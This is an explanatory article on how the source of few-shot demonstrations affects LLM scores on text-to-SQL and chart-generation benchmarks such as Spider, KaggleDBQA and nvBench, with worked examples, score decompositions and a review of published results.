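# When few-shot examples and test questions come from the same benchmark: evaluating LLMs that write database queries and charts

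## How few-shot tests of query and chart generators are built

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the language that most relational databases accept. Text-to-vis is the task of turning such a question into a chart. Both serve people who need information from a database but cannot write the query themselves, and most current systems use large language models (LLMs). Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are public collections of questions paired with reference answers. In many of these tests, the model sees a few worked examples before the question, usually from the same benchmark. A high score may partly reflect that similarity and may not carry over to other databases or users.

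### One question, two answers

Suppose a college keeps a database with two tables. `Course` holds each course title with the id of the teacher, and `Faculty` holds the teachers:

| id | name | sex | age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada Moore | F | 51 |
| 2 | Ben Ortiz | M | 38 |
| 3 | Carla Singh | F | 44 |

The names and structure of the tables and columns, together with the links between them, make up the schema. Someone now asks "how many male and female faculties do we have?" The slightly odd wording comes from Luo, Tang and colleagues, in *Synthesizing Natural Language to Visualization (NL2VIS) Benchmarks from NL2SQL Benchmarks*, who give this SQL answer:

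```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM Faculty GROUP BY sex
```

The query groups the rows by sex and counts each group, so on this table it returns 2 and 1. A chart query contains the same request for data plus an instruction on how to draw it. In the Visualization Query Language, the notation that Wu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Visualization from Natural Language via Large Language Models*, work with, a pie chart of the same figures would be:

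```
VISUALIZE pie SELECT sex, COUNT(sex) FROM Faculty GROUP BY sex
```

A short conversion program turns that line into code for a charting tool such as Vega-Lite, which draws the pie.

To write either query, the model has to work out that "male and female" refers to the column `sex`, a word that does not occur in the question. Researchers call this matching of words to tables and columns schema linking. The model also has to decide whether to label the counts, which the question leaves open. The SQL answer above returns two numbers without showing which one counts the women. A query that began `SELECT sex, COUNT(*)` would arguably serve the user better, but a scorer that compares it with this reference would mark it wrong. Benchmarks have many such conventions, and a model can pick them up from examples.

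### Demonstrations in the prompt

A worked example in the prompt, consisting of a question, a table description and the correct output, is a demonstration. Here is a prompt with two of them, ahead of the test question:

```
Write an SQL query that answers the last question.

Tables: Highschooler(ID, name, grade)
Question: What is Kyle's id?
SQL: SELECT ID FROM Highschooler WHERE name = "Kyle"

Tables: cars_data(cylinders, ...)
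Question: What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?
SQL: SELECT COUNT(*) FROM cars_data WHERE cylinders > 4

Tables: Faculty(id, name, sex, age), Course(title, taught_by)
Question: How many male and female faculties do we have?
SQL:
```

Kyle's id is an example in Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023), in *How to Prompt LLMs for Text-to-SQL*, and the question about cars appears in Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, the paper that introduced the benchmark of that name. The model continues the text after the last "SQL:", and the continuation is its answer. Its internal weights stay as they were; the demonstrations affect the answer only as part of the input. This is in-context learning. Wu and colleagues write it as

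ŷ = LLM(I, f(x₁, y₁), …, f(xₖ, yₖ), f(xₜ, ·)),

where I is the instruction, each (x, y) is a question with its correct output, f is the layout that turns the pair into text, and xₜ is the test question, whose output slot stays empty. The number of demonstrations, k, usually lies between 0 and 20. A test with k = 0 is "zero-shot", and one with a handful of demonstrations is "few-shot". In-context learning is one of five current approaches in the survey by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL*. The others are fine-tuning (further training on question–query pairs), agents that use tools, retrieval of outside material, and reinforcement learning. Many systems combine several of them.

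Testers draw demonstrations from a collection called the example pool. The simplest method is to show the same set before every test question. Chang and Fosler-Lussier instead draw at random, picking M databases from Spider's training part and K question–query pairs for each. They repeat the whole experiment three times and average the results, since a single draw may be lucky. Wu and colleagues retrieve by similarity, so each test question is shown with the most closely related examples in the pool. Retrieval makes the pool's contents matter more, because if the pool contains a near copy of the test question, a good retriever will find it, while a random draw will probably miss it.

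Both teams took the example pool and the test questions from the same benchmark. We call this single-source evaluation. It is the convenient default because a benchmark normally has training and test sets in the same format.

### Four benchmarks

Spider has been the standard text-to-SQL benchmark since 2018. Yu and colleagues had eleven computer science students spend about 1,000 hours on its 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases. About 70 came from college courses, tutorials, textbooks and similar sources. Another 40 or so were published designs that the team filled with data, and the remaining 90 were based on Wikipedia tables. The team replaced abbreviated column names with ordinary words, such as `stu_id` with "student id", and left out questions that were vague or needed knowledge from outside the database.

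BIRD is larger and messier than Spider. In *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) assembled 12,751 question–query pairs over 95 databases. These databases average 549,000 rows each, compared with about 2,000 in Spider. The team took 32% of the databases from Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, and 48% from a Czech repository of relational data, and built the rest from open tables. Crowd workers wrote the questions. Two annotators then independently wrote a SQL query for each question, and experts settled the disagreements. Many questions come with a written hint, such as that "center" means `pos = C` in a basketball table.

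Lee, Polozov and Richardson (2021) designed KaggleDBQA, a small benchmark, as a check on Spider. It has 272 questions on eight real Kaggle databases, which keep their original column names, such as `t_fed_rev` for total federal revenue. The question writers saw descriptions of the columns instead of their names. As a result, only 8.7% of the questions mention every column that the query filters on, compared with 39.2% in Spider's development set, which most researchers test on. BIRD and KaggleDBQA both draw on Kaggle, so anyone who pairs them should check for shared databases.

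nvBench is the main benchmark for charts, with 25,750 pairs of a question and a chart query, 7,247 distinct charts and 153 databases. Luo and colleagues synthesised it from Spider. Their program treats a Spider query as a tree, deletes or adds branches, and attaches a chart type. A trained classifier then throws out unreadable charts, such as pies with too many slices. Finally the program adapts Spider's question to the chart with stock phrases, and smooths the result by machine translation into another language and back. The question about the college became "show the proportion about how many male and female faculties do we have?" Where the program had deleted part of a query, which happened for about a quarter of the charts, two doctoral students reworded the question by hand.

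nvBench and Spider are not independent. Experts and crowd workers judged more than 80% of the nvBench questions to be handwritten, which Luo and colleagues attributed to the amount of text taken directly from Spider's annotators. nvBench also inherits Spider's tidied column names. A test with Spider demonstrations and nvBench questions would therefore change little besides the output language.

### How much the demonstrations share with the test

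Demonstrations can overlap with a test question to four degrees. Researchers name these degrees inconsistently, and "domain" in particular may mean a database, a subject area or a whole dataset.

| Overlap | Example for the question about male and female faculty | Common names |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | The same query under a different wording | Leakage |
| Same database | Another question about `Faculty` or `Course` | In-domain, single-domain |
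| Same benchmark, other databases | A Spider question about cars | Cross-domain, out-of-domain |
| Another benchmark | A BIRD question about basketball | No fixed name |

In the datasets before Spider, the same query often appeared in both training and test data. Yu and colleagues point out that each query had some four to ten paraphrased questions, and that these datasets were usually split by question rather than by query. A system could then score well by recognising which stored template to use. nvBench (Luo, Tang and Li, 2021) could have the same problem, since it has 3.7 wordings per chart on average. The paper shows one scatter plot about journalists with two different requests for it. To prevent such overlap, Chang and Fosler-Lussier remove from the same-database pool every pair whose query has the same template as the test item.

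Few-shot examples from the same database as the test question show the model which columns exist, what users call them and how the tables join. A test that includes such examples can be fair. Lee and colleagues argue that whoever installs a text-to-SQL system could write ten or so in an hour or two, and they set aside 30% of the questions on each KaggleDBQA database to serve as examples. The resulting score applies to databases for which someone has written examples. In earlier nvBench experiments, the training and test sets shared databases, apparently because the data was split at random. Wu and colleagues found this overlap in the training data of a previous system and added a split with no shared databases.

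Spider's official split keeps all questions about one database on the same side. Many researchers treat this as a test of generalisation, and it does test generalisation to new schemas, but much else stays constant across the split. The same small group of students wrote the questions on both sides with the schema in front of them, which encourages wording that repeats the column names. They had to cover the same list of SQL constructions for every database, and where several queries would give the same result, they all had to use the same pattern. Yu and colleagues had a good reason for that rule, because inconsistent answers hinder training, but it also means that a demonstration about cars carries information about how the reference query for a question about a college will look.

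*Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (Suhr, Chang and colleagues, 2020) compares Spider with eight older datasets and shows how far such habits differ between them. In one of the older datasets, a request for "papers on semantic parsing" must return the column `paperid`, although the table also has a `title` column that most readers would prefer. In another, a "good restaurant" always means one with a rating above 2.5. A model can't infer either convention from the question or the schema. Suhr and colleagues regard such conventions as hard or impossible to learn without examples from the same dataset, and they found conventions about which column to return in nearly all of the eight. Few-shot examples from another benchmark don't show the convention a model needs and may follow the wrong one.

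### Measuring the effect of the source

Let A(s,t) be a model's accuracy on test questions from benchmark t when the demonstrations come from benchmark s, and let A(0,t) be its accuracy on the same questions with no demonstrations. The same-source advantage on t is

A(t,t) − A(s,t).

Both terms use the same questions, databases and scoring, so apart from chance the difference comes from the demonstrations. If A(s,t) is lower than A(0,t), the foreign demonstrations did harm, and part of the advantage comes from avoiding that harm.

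Most papers do not allow this subtraction. They report a system with demonstrations from s on the questions of s and then on those of t, which gives A(s,s) − A(s,t). Here the test questions change as well, and the drop splits into two parts:

A(s,s) − A(s,t) = [A(t,t) − A(s,t)] + [A(s,s) − A(t,t)].

A(t,t) − A(s,t) is the same-source advantage. A(s,s) − A(t,t) measures how much easier s is than t when each has its own demonstrations, and it would remain even if the source of the demonstrations had no effect. This decomposition follows Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, who call the total, A(s,s) − A(s,t), the source drop and the same-source advantage the target drop.

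Their thought experiment can be restated with demonstrations in place of training data. A model with demonstrations from A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C, a drop of 15 points. With demonstrations from B, it would have scored 80 on B, so 5 points of that drop reflect the same-source advantage and the other 10 reflect harder questions. With demonstrations from C, it would have scored only 70 on C, so the same-source advantage there is minus 5 points, meaning the demonstrations from A worked better than C's own.

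Calderon and colleagues measured more than 14,000 domain shifts across seven language tasks and found that when a model scored much lower on the target domain than on the source domain, the reason was often that the target was harder. The source of the demonstrations affected few-shot models, though less than the source of the training data affected fine-tuned ones. None of the seven tasks involved databases, so these results suggest but don't establish that the effect is modest for SQL and charts.

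The missing figure is usually A(t,t), because measuring it requires a pool of examples from the target benchmark, and a small benchmark has few to spare. KaggleDBQA's reserved questions concern the same databases as its test questions, so using them directly would measure the benefit of knowing the database together with the benefit of knowing the benchmark. To isolate the benchmark's contribution, a tester would have to draw the demonstrations for each database from the other seven. A tester could also use examples from each benchmark to test on both. The average of A(s,s) − A(s,t) and A(t,t) − A(t,s) equals the average same-source advantage, since the difference in difficulty cancels, but this still requires a pool from each benchmark.

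### What counts as correct

Exact accuracy is the share of outputs whose structure matches the reference query part by part. Spider's version breaks both queries into clauses and compares the contents of each clause as a set, so the order of the columns does not matter, and it ignores constants such as names and numbers. nvBench's version compares the output and the reference as trees. Execution accuracy, the main measure on BIRD, is the share of outputs that return the same result as the reference when run.

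The two can disagree in either direction. Take the question "Which faculty members are older than 34?", with the reference

```
SELECT name FROM Faculty WHERE age > 34
```

If the model writes `age >= 35` instead of `age > 34`, the query means the same because ages here are whole numbers. Execution accuracy counts it as correct, but exact accuracy counts it as wrong because the operator is different. If the model omits the condition and writes only `SELECT name FROM Faculty`, exact accuracy correctly counts the query as wrong. Execution accuracy counts it as correct because everyone in this table happens to be over 34.

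The example is adapted from *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020), which measured both kinds of error on Spider. Across 21 submitted systems, exact matching had a false negative rate of 2.5% on average and 8.1% in the worst case. Running queries on a single database failed to distinguish about 5% of slightly altered, mostly wrong queries from the reference. Zhong, Yu and Klein propose running each query on a small set of databases chosen to expose such differences.

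The size of the same-source advantage can depend on the measure. Demonstrations from Spider follow the pattern that Spider's annotators agreed on, and a model that copies it gains exact accuracy even on questions where its own query already returned the right rows. An advantage that appears in exact accuracy but not in execution accuracy is probably a matter of SQL style. Execution accuracy still depends on some conventions, so a model that returns titles where the reference returns `paperid` fails on both measures.

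## Spider examples tested on Spider and on KaggleDBQA

Few studies have run the same test questions with demonstrations from two different benchmarks. Chang and Fosler-Lussier (2023) came close in *Selective Demonstrations for Cross-domain Text-to-SQL*. They drew demonstrations from Spider's training set and tested them on questions from Spider's development set and KaggleDBQA, then repeated both tests with demonstrations about the test database itself. The scores are dated because their main model was Codex, a code-writing model that OpenAI has since discontinued, but the design is still the most informative one available on this question.

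### One pool, two test sets

The example pool contained 7,000 question–query pairs on 140 Spider databases. Each prompt included four of these databases with five pairs each, followed by the test database and the test question. In the same-database condition, the prompt included up to 30 other randomly drawn questions about the test database. Chang and Fosler-Lussier kept the template filter and the three repeated draws from their earlier study, and measured execution accuracy.

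They also tried choosing the Spider examples by the SQL that a question probably needs. Suppose someone asks the college database which teacher gives the most courses. The model first answers without any demonstrations, and might write:

```
SELECT taught_by FROM Course GROUP BY taught_by ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1
```

Codex had already written a first attempt of this kind for every question in the pool. A search program ranks the pool by how many SQL keywords and schema names each attempt shares with the attempt for the new question, giving rare terms more weight. A question about which airport has the most flights would rank high, although it has nothing to do with teaching. The model then answers again with the top-ranked examples in the prompt.

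| Demonstrations in the prompt | Spider | KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7 | 26.8 |
| 20 from Spider's training set, random | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| 20 from Spider's training set, most similar question | 81.2 | 42.6 |
| 20 from Spider's training set, most similar predicted SQL | 82.1 | 53.3 |
| 30 about the test database, random | 84.6 | 71.7 |

Subtracting the Spider rows from the last row gives the shortfall, meaning how far Spider demonstrations fall behind same-database ones:

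| Choice of Spider demonstrations | Shortfall on Spider | Shortfall on KaggleDBQA |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.6 − 78.7 = 5.9 | 71.7 − 38.0 = 33.7 |
| Most similar predicted SQL | 84.6 − 82.1 = 2.5 | 71.7 − 53.3 = 18.4 |

Same-database examples appear to matter much less on Spider than on KaggleDBQA. On Spider, with a good search method, they add 2.5 points, or about 26 questions out of some 1,050, and few companies would pay a SQL expert for that gain. Chang and Fosler-Lussier's system, ODIS, scored 85.2 on Spider, above the last row, without any human-written examples about the test database. It used 20 Spider demonstrations and five machine-made ones about the test database. On KaggleDBQA the same system scored 54.8, which is 16.9 points below the last row.

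At least three factors could keep the shortfall on Spider small. Codex already answered three quarters of the Spider questions unaided, leaving little room to improve. Spider's questions often name the columns they need, so a model can manage without having seen example queries on the database. The third factor, and the only one that is a same-source advantage, is that Spider's training examples and test questions come from the same annotators and follow the same conventions.

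### How much of the gap comes from the source

The KaggleDBQA shortfall is the sum of two effects:

A(own database) − A(Spider) = [A(own database) − A(other KaggleDBQA databases)] + [A(other KaggleDBQA databases) − A(Spider)].

The first bracket is the value of knowing the database, and the second is the same-source advantage. Chang and Fosler-Lussier did not test examples from the other seven KaggleDBQA databases, so we cannot tell how the 33.7 or 18.4 points divide between the two. The same-source advantage is unlikely to exceed these totals, because that would require examples about other databases to work better than examples about the test database.

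Lee and colleagues ran the missing comparison for RAT-SQL, an older parser that learns from training data instead of demonstrations. After training on Spider alone, it reached 13.6% exact accuracy on KaggleDBQA. Further training on the other seven databases raised this to 16.8%, and further training on 6 to 16 examples from the test database raised it to 18.0%. With both, it reached 22.8%. So learning the benchmark's general conventions added about 3 points, compared with about 4 from learning about the particular database. When the parser also received descriptions of the columns, training on the other seven databases added 6 points, though some of that probably came from learning to use the descriptions. Because RAT-SQL was a weak system on this benchmark and the measure was exact accuracy, these results are weak evidence of the size of the effect in Codex, but they do suggest that the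 second bracket is above zero.

The unequal difficulty of the benchmarks also distorts the comparison. Codex without demonstrations got 73% of the KaggleDBQA questions wrong, so its score had three times as far to rise there as on Spider. A fairer measure is the gain from Spider examples as a share of the gain from same-database examples. With the best choice of examples, this share was 72% on Spider (6.4 of 8.9 points) and 59% on KaggleDBQA (26.5 of 44.9 points). With random choice, the shares were 34% and 25%. Spider examples still did relatively better on Spider, but the contrast is far milder than the one between the shortfalls of 2.5 and 18.4 points.

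The number of demonstrations also differed, 20 against 30, but this probably mattered little on Spider. In their earlier study of prompts, Chang and Fosler-Lussier gave Codex equal numbers of examples and found 82.5% accuracy with 16 from the same database and 76.5% with 16 from one other Spider database. That 6-point gap is close to the 5.9 above. With four examples of either kind, the gap was only 1.4 points, and a single example of either kind gave slightly lower accuracy than none. Accuracy kept rising with more same-database examples but levelled off early with examples from other databases.

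The number of same-database examples may matter a great deal on KaggleDBQA. Chang and Fosler-Lussier report a run with human-written same-database examples, apparently five per prompt, chosen to cover different parts of the model's first attempt. It scored 82.4 on Spider and 52.9 on KaggleDBQA, practically the same as 20 well-chosen Spider examples. The shortfall of 18.4 points is therefore relative to a large number of same-database examples. KaggleDBQA averages 34 questions per database, and three of its eight databases have fewer than 30, so prompts meant to hold 30 examples must have held fewer for those three. The score of 71.7 shows what Codex could do after seeing nearly all the other questions about a database.

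Eight databases are also a small sample, so a single one with unusual columns can shift the average noticeably. Repeating the random draws does not reduce that uncertainty. A later section calculates confidence intervals for it. Finally, the KaggleDBQA prompts included official column descriptions as comments, while the Spider prompts did not. This affects comparisons between the two benchmarks but not between rows within the same benchmark.

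### The case for transfer

The same table supports a more optimistic reading, that Spider examples teach models more than Spider's peculiarities, since all three models tested gained at least 19 points on KaggleDBQA. The examples nearly doubled the first model's KaggleDBQA score, from 26.8 to 53.3, and helped it far less on Spider. The other two models show the same pattern. ChatGPT rose from 25.7 to 45.6 on KaggleDBQA and from 75.7 to 80.7 on Spider. CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, rose from 18.8 to 37.9 on KaggleDBQA and from 70.7 to 75.6 on Spider.

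We think this reading is correct but incomplete. It rules out the claim that examples from one benchmark are useless on another. But a test on Spider alone would have understated both how much Spider examples can help with an unfamiliar database and how many errors they leave. With the best 20 Spider examples, Codex still got 47% of the KaggleDBQA questions wrong, and the 30 same-database examples removed about two fifths of those errors.

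### Questions or queries?

To find out which part of a same-database demonstration helps, Chang and Fosler-Lussier replaced one half of each:

| Question | SQL | Effect on Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Large gain on both benchmarks, still growing at 30 examples |
| Real | Codex's own attempt without demonstrations | Some gain on Spider, none on KaggleDBQA |
| Written by Codex from the SQL | Real | Large gain on both, growing with the number of examples |
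| Real | Real, but swapped between questions | Much lower than with correct pairs |

They concluded that the most important factor is the distribution of SQL queries, meaning which columns, conditions and constructions a database's queries tend to use. Real queries helped even when the questions paired with them were machine-written, while real questions helped little without real queries.

A case from Lee and colleagues shows why this is plausible. KaggleDBQA has a database of pesticide tests, and one question asks "How many samples come from other countries?" The table has a `country` column that looks right, but the reference query uses `origin`, where the code 2 stands for imported goods. Examples from other databases would not reveal this, however many the model saw, but one query with `WHERE origin = 2` would.

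The comparison is somewhat biased against real questions. Codex gets about 73% of KaggleDBQA questions wrong when it writes the SQL unaided, so most demonstrations in the second row pair a real question with wrong SQL. The third row pairs real SQL with Codex's descriptions of it, which are usually adequate. Since the fourth row shows that wrong pairs hurt performance, some of the apparent advantage of real SQL must come from having more correct pairs. A fairer test would put the same number of errors in both conditions.

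*RingSQL* (2026) describes a method for making training data in which an LLM rephrases questions written from templates. When the rephrasing prompt contained no examples, models trained on the resulting data scored lower on Spider but slightly higher on two versions of Spider with reworded questions. The examples had made the rephrased questions more likely to name columns, as Spider's questions often do. This result concerns training data rather than demonstrations at test time, but it shows that a few examples are enough to pass on a benchmark's phrasing.

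Another ODIS comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the SQL's source. A program created artificial examples by taking query templates from Spider's training set and filling them with columns and values from the test database. Codex wrote a question for each query and then translated the question back into SQL, and the program discarded any example where the two queries gave different results. The remaining examples were about the test database but had Spider's query patterns. Five of them per prompt gave 81.5 on Spider and 45.2 on KaggleDBQA. Human-written examples about the same databases, selected by the same method, gave 82.4 and 52.9.

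Replacing human examples with artificial ones lowered the score by 0.9 points on Spider and by 7.7 points on KaggleDBQA. On Spider, the templates came from the test's own benchmark, so the drop there is roughly the effect of using artificial examples. The additional 6.8 points on KaggleDBQA could come from using another benchmark's query patterns. If so, they would be a same-source effect with knowledge of the database held fixed. But the artificial examples for KaggleDBQA were probably also worse, because Codex had to check them and it handled those databases poorly. The quality of the examples clearly mattered, since a cruder program for filling the templates lowered the scores to 79.5 on Spider and 33.8 on KaggleDBQA.

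### Why foreign examples help

People ask databases for a fairly small range of things. Li, Mimno and Jo (2026), in *Are LLMs Overkill for Databases?*, collected 20,489 queries over 376 databases and replaced every table name, column name and constant with a placeholder. `SELECT name FROM Faculty WHERE sex = 'F'` becomes

```
SELECT variable FROM variable WHERE variable = string
```

which is one of the two most common templates. The other simply counts the rows of a table. Of 4,587 templates in all, 42 cover 30% of the queries, 140 cover half and 605 cover 70%.

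Because query templates repeat so often, a pool of 7,000 Spider examples will contain the right template for a large share of KaggleDBQA questions, and a search by predicted SQL can find it. This fits the Codex results. Random Spider examples, which seldom match the test question's template, added 11.2 points on KaggleDBQA, and searching by predicted SQL added another 15.3. When Chang and Fosler-Lussier searched with the correct query instead of the model's first attempt, the score rose from 53.3 to 56.2.

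A template omits details that someone unfamiliar with the database wouldn't know. For example, it shows that a query needs a condition but not whether the condition belongs on `country` or `origin`. Examples from other databases can supply the template, but the missing details have to come from the schema, its documentation or same-database examples. That would explain why even the correct template, found using the answer, left the score 15.5 points below the score with 30 same-database examples.

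The template counts have two limitations. More than half of the queries come from Spider and only 244 from KaggleDBQA, and the study does not report how many KaggleDBQA queries have a template that also occurs in Spider. Spider also tends to have two wordings for each query, which may make its templates look more common than they are. Rare templates matter too, because covering 90% of the queries takes 2,565 templates, more than half of the total, and a benchmark with harder queries will use more of the rare ones.

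### Other Spider prompts on KaggleDBQA

An, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Based Few-Shot Selection for In-Context Learning*, used a different search method, Skill-KNN, to choose Spider examples for test questions from Spider and KaggleDBQA. An LLM first describes the operations each question requires, such as joining two tables and counting the distinct values in a column. The program then picks the four Spider examples with the closest descriptions. With Codex, replacing random examples with those chosen by the best version of Skill-KNN raised the score from 74.2 to 77.4 on Spider (3.2 points) and from 27.9 to 43.0 on KaggleDBQA (15.1 points). Three other OpenAI models gained between 14.7 and 16.2 points on KaggleDBQA.

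These gains are close to those from searching by predicted SQL, 3.4 and 15.3 points, although the prompts had four examples instead of 20. Both teams found that the choice of examples matters much more when the test questions come from a different benchmark. Difficulty alone is unlikely to be the reason, because BIRD was also hard for Codex, at 38.4% with random examples, yet Skill-KNN raised that score by only 2.4 points, apparently with examples from BIRD's own training set. An and colleagues reported several versions of their method on the same test questions, so the best result probably overstates its performance slightly.

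A fixed set of Spider examples helped much less. *Adapt and Decompose* (Arora, Bhaisaheb et al., 2023) used the same 16 examples for every KaggleDBQA question. They came from four Spider databases and together covered every SQL operation in the pool. GPT-3.5's score rose from 21.1% without examples to 24.4% with them, and the score of the related model text-davinci-003 rose from 19.4% to 21.1%. Covering every operation once seems less useful than showing several examples of the operation the question needs.

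The team then adapted the 16 examples to each test database. For each one, an LLM wrote a query with the same structure for the new schema, then a matching question. With the adapted examples, text-davinci-003 reached 30.6%, but GPT-3.5 reached only 25.6%. The adapted prompt also had room for data types, sample values and column descriptions, which the fixed prompt omitted, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from adapting the examples. Some of the baselines are unreliable, since three of them have identical scores on all eight databases. Scores varied widely between databases. The best prompt, which also split each question into steps, scored 64% on a database of nuclear power plants and 21% on one of hip-hop releases.

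Arora and colleagues' error analysis is perhaps more useful than their scores. For the question "What's the most common type of crime?", the reference query returns only the type. The model's query also returned the number of crimes, so execution accuracy counted it as wrong. Extra columns like this made up 42% of the errors they analysed, and the adapted examples did not remove them. Strict scoring therefore accounts for part of the low KaggleDBQA score. It may also explain part of the jump to 71.7, since 30 real examples about a database repeatedly show the model which columns to return.

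### Are same-database examples fair?

Lee and colleagues argue that a test that allows no examples from the test database is stricter than practice, because writing them takes an hour or two, a small part of the work of preparing an application. Companies usually also have documentation for their databases, which Lee and colleagues consider fair to use. This reasoning supports treating the 71.7 as more realistic than the lower scores. They therefore made the test with examples the main one for KaggleDBQA and kept the test without them, on the same questions, for comparison.

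Chang and Fosler-Lussier object that writing examples requires SQL professionals, and that a system that needs new examples for every database has lost much of its generality. Both sides have a point, depending on the user. A hospital that will query one database for ten years can spend an afternoon writing examples, but a service that lets customers upload any spreadsheet can't write new ones for each upload.

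For a database where nobody has written examples, the relevant Codex scores on KaggleDBQA are 53.3 with Spider demonstrations and 54.8 with machine-made ones added. For a database with a maintained collection of examples, the score of 71.7 is more relevant, though probably still too high. Five people wrote ten questions each for every KaggleDBQA database, and the paper's three authors wrote the SQL. The demonstrations for a test question therefore usually included other questions by the same person, with answers in the same style. A developer who invents examples before launch has to guess what users will ask and how they will phrase it.

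Neither situation corresponds to the Spider score of 82.1. It describes new databases that share Spider's tidy column names and annotation habits.

### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the Spider and KaggleDBQA comparison with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work is *SQL-Exchange*, in which Daviran, Lin and Rafiei (2025) rewrote examples from one database to fit another, much as Arora and colleagues did but on a larger scale. For instance, a query that counts the clients in a Czech district can become one that counts the races at a Formula 1 circuit. They made more than 100,000 such rewrites, mainly with Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and found that the rewritten examples led to higher accuracy than the originals or no examples. This agrees with the idea that a query's structure, but not its tables and columns, carries over to another database. But they always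 moved examples within Spider or within BIRD, so the result doesn't show whether rewriting helps when the examples and test questions come from different benchmarks.

It's hard to predict what a repetition would find. Models have improved greatly since Codex, but their Spider scores without demonstrations have not always risen much. *AGRO-SQL* (2025) lists 77.6% for GPT-5.1, 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, against 75.7% for Codex, although details of the scoring may differ. GPT-5.1 is far better at programming than Codex, so many of its remaining errors on Spider are probably cases where its query follows different conventions from the reference query, or where the reference itself is wrong. Demonstrations from the same benchmark could still correct the errors of convention, and the same-source advantage would then persist even in models that need no help with SQL.

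In the same paper, however, training on another benchmark's examples also raised a model's Spider score. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 68.4% on Spider before further training and 88.4% after training on BIRD alone, higher than all three of the large models. This suggests that some of what a model has to learn for Spider is common to both benchmarks, although some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the required format. Fine-tuning on thousands of pairs is also very different from showing 20 in a prompt.

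## Chart generation on nvBench with shared databases, held-out databases and other benchmarks

The most detailed few-shot experiments on chart generation compare databases rather than benchmarks. Wu and colleagues ran them in 2023 with OpenAI models that have since been replaced, so the absolute scores are out of date. The differences between the scores are still useful because they show how strongly a result on nvBench depends on how researchers split it.

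### Two ways to divide nvBench

Wu and colleagues used both splits of nvBench. Training and test questions share databases in the older, random split, while the split they made holds out the test databases. They drew the few-shot examples from each split's training set, so the examples always came from nvBench.

The prompted models received 20 demonstrations, with database tables written as the SQL commands that would create them. T5-Base (a small language model) and ncNet (an earlier chart model) were instead trained on nvBench's training set. The table below shows the percentage of correct answers.

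| Model | Exact, shared | Exact, held-out | Execution, shared | Execution, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 87 | 58 | 77 | 70 |
| gpt-4 | 83 | 61 | 74 | 72 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-16k | 59 | 56 | 59 | 63 |
| T5-Base | 93 | 71 | 82 | 72 |
| ncNet | 77 | 26 | – | – |

Older trained models did even worse than ncNet on new databases. Seq2Vis, the first neural model for nvBench, fell from 66% on the random split to 2%, and a standard Transformer network fell from 73% to 3%. Almost everything these two models had learned was specific to their training databases, which the random split alone could not have shown.

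The prompted models lost less, but text-davinci-003 still lost 29 points of exact accuracy, which is a large drop. With shared databases, a search for similar examples can find other questions about the test database, and some may be near copies, such as the same request reworded. If the pool has a bar chart and the test asks for a pie chart of the same counts, the model has little to do except change the chart type.

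### Why the gap shrinks on execution accuracy

On execution accuracy, the gap between the splits falls to 7 points for text-davinci-003 and 2 points for gpt-4, and gpt-3.5-turbo-16k scored higher on the held-out databases. New databases seem to matter less when scoring is based on the chart instead of the query, but two problems with the data make the execution gap look smaller than it probably was.

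On held-out databases, text-davinci-003 drew the right chart for 70% of the questions but matched the reference query for only 58%. At least 12% of its answers were therefore correct charts produced by a query written differently from the reference. In Wu and colleagues' example, a line chart of payments per month, one query selects `COUNT(date)` and another selects `date_count`, with the same result. Examples about the test database are a more reliable guide to the form of the reference query than examples about other databases.

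The execution scores on shared databases, however, are strange. A query identical to the reference should produce the same chart, so execution accuracy should never be lower than exact accuracy, but it was 10 points lower for text-davinci-003 and 11 points lower for T5-Base. Wu and colleagues' breakdown for prompts with a single demonstration suggests that the problem is with charts that need several tables. On shared databases, text-davinci-003 scored 64% on both measures when the chart needed one table, but 53% on exact accuracy and 47% on execution accuracy when it needed several. On these multi-table charts, execution accuracy was 4 to 9 points below exact accuracy for all eleven ways of describing the tables that the team tried.

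Either the scorer failed to run some correct multi-table queries, or the exact comparison did not detect some mistakes in how the model joined the tables. If the first explanation is right, the true execution accuracy of text-davinci-003 on shared databases would be at least 87%, and the gap between shared and held-out databases would be at least 17 points instead of 7. For gpt-4, the gap would be at least 11 points instead of 2.

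The other problem is that the two test sets contain different mixtures of questions. Wu and colleagues do not state the share of multi-table questions directly, but their averages reveal it. If p is that share, then

overall accuracy = (1 − p) × single-table accuracy + p × multi-table accuracy.

One prompt layout describes each column in a template sentence. With shared databases, its execution accuracy was 61% on single-table questions, 28% on multi-table questions and 49% overall, so the share of multi-table questions was p = (61 − 49)/(61 − 28), or about 36%. With held-out databases, the accuracies were 57%, 20% and 55%, so p = (57 − 55)/(57 − 20), or about 5%. The other layouts give similar shares, allowing for rounding.

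Multi-table questions are much harder, so the held-out test set is easier in this respect. Separating the two kinds of question shows how much this hides. These are again the results for text-davinci-003 with one demonstration, this time with the tables written as SQL commands:

| Measure and question type | Shared | Held-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, one table | 64 | 39 | 25 |
| Exact, several tables | 53 | 17 | 36 |
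| Execution, one table | 64 | 58 | 6 |
| Execution, several tables | 47 | 25 | 22 |

Overall, the reported execution scores were 58% with shared databases and 55% with held-out databases, a gap of 3 points. If 35% of the held-out questions had also needed several tables, the held-out score would have been 0.65 × 58 + 0.35 × 25, or about 46%, and the gap would have been 12 points. The same correction raises the gap in exact accuracy from 23 to 30 points.

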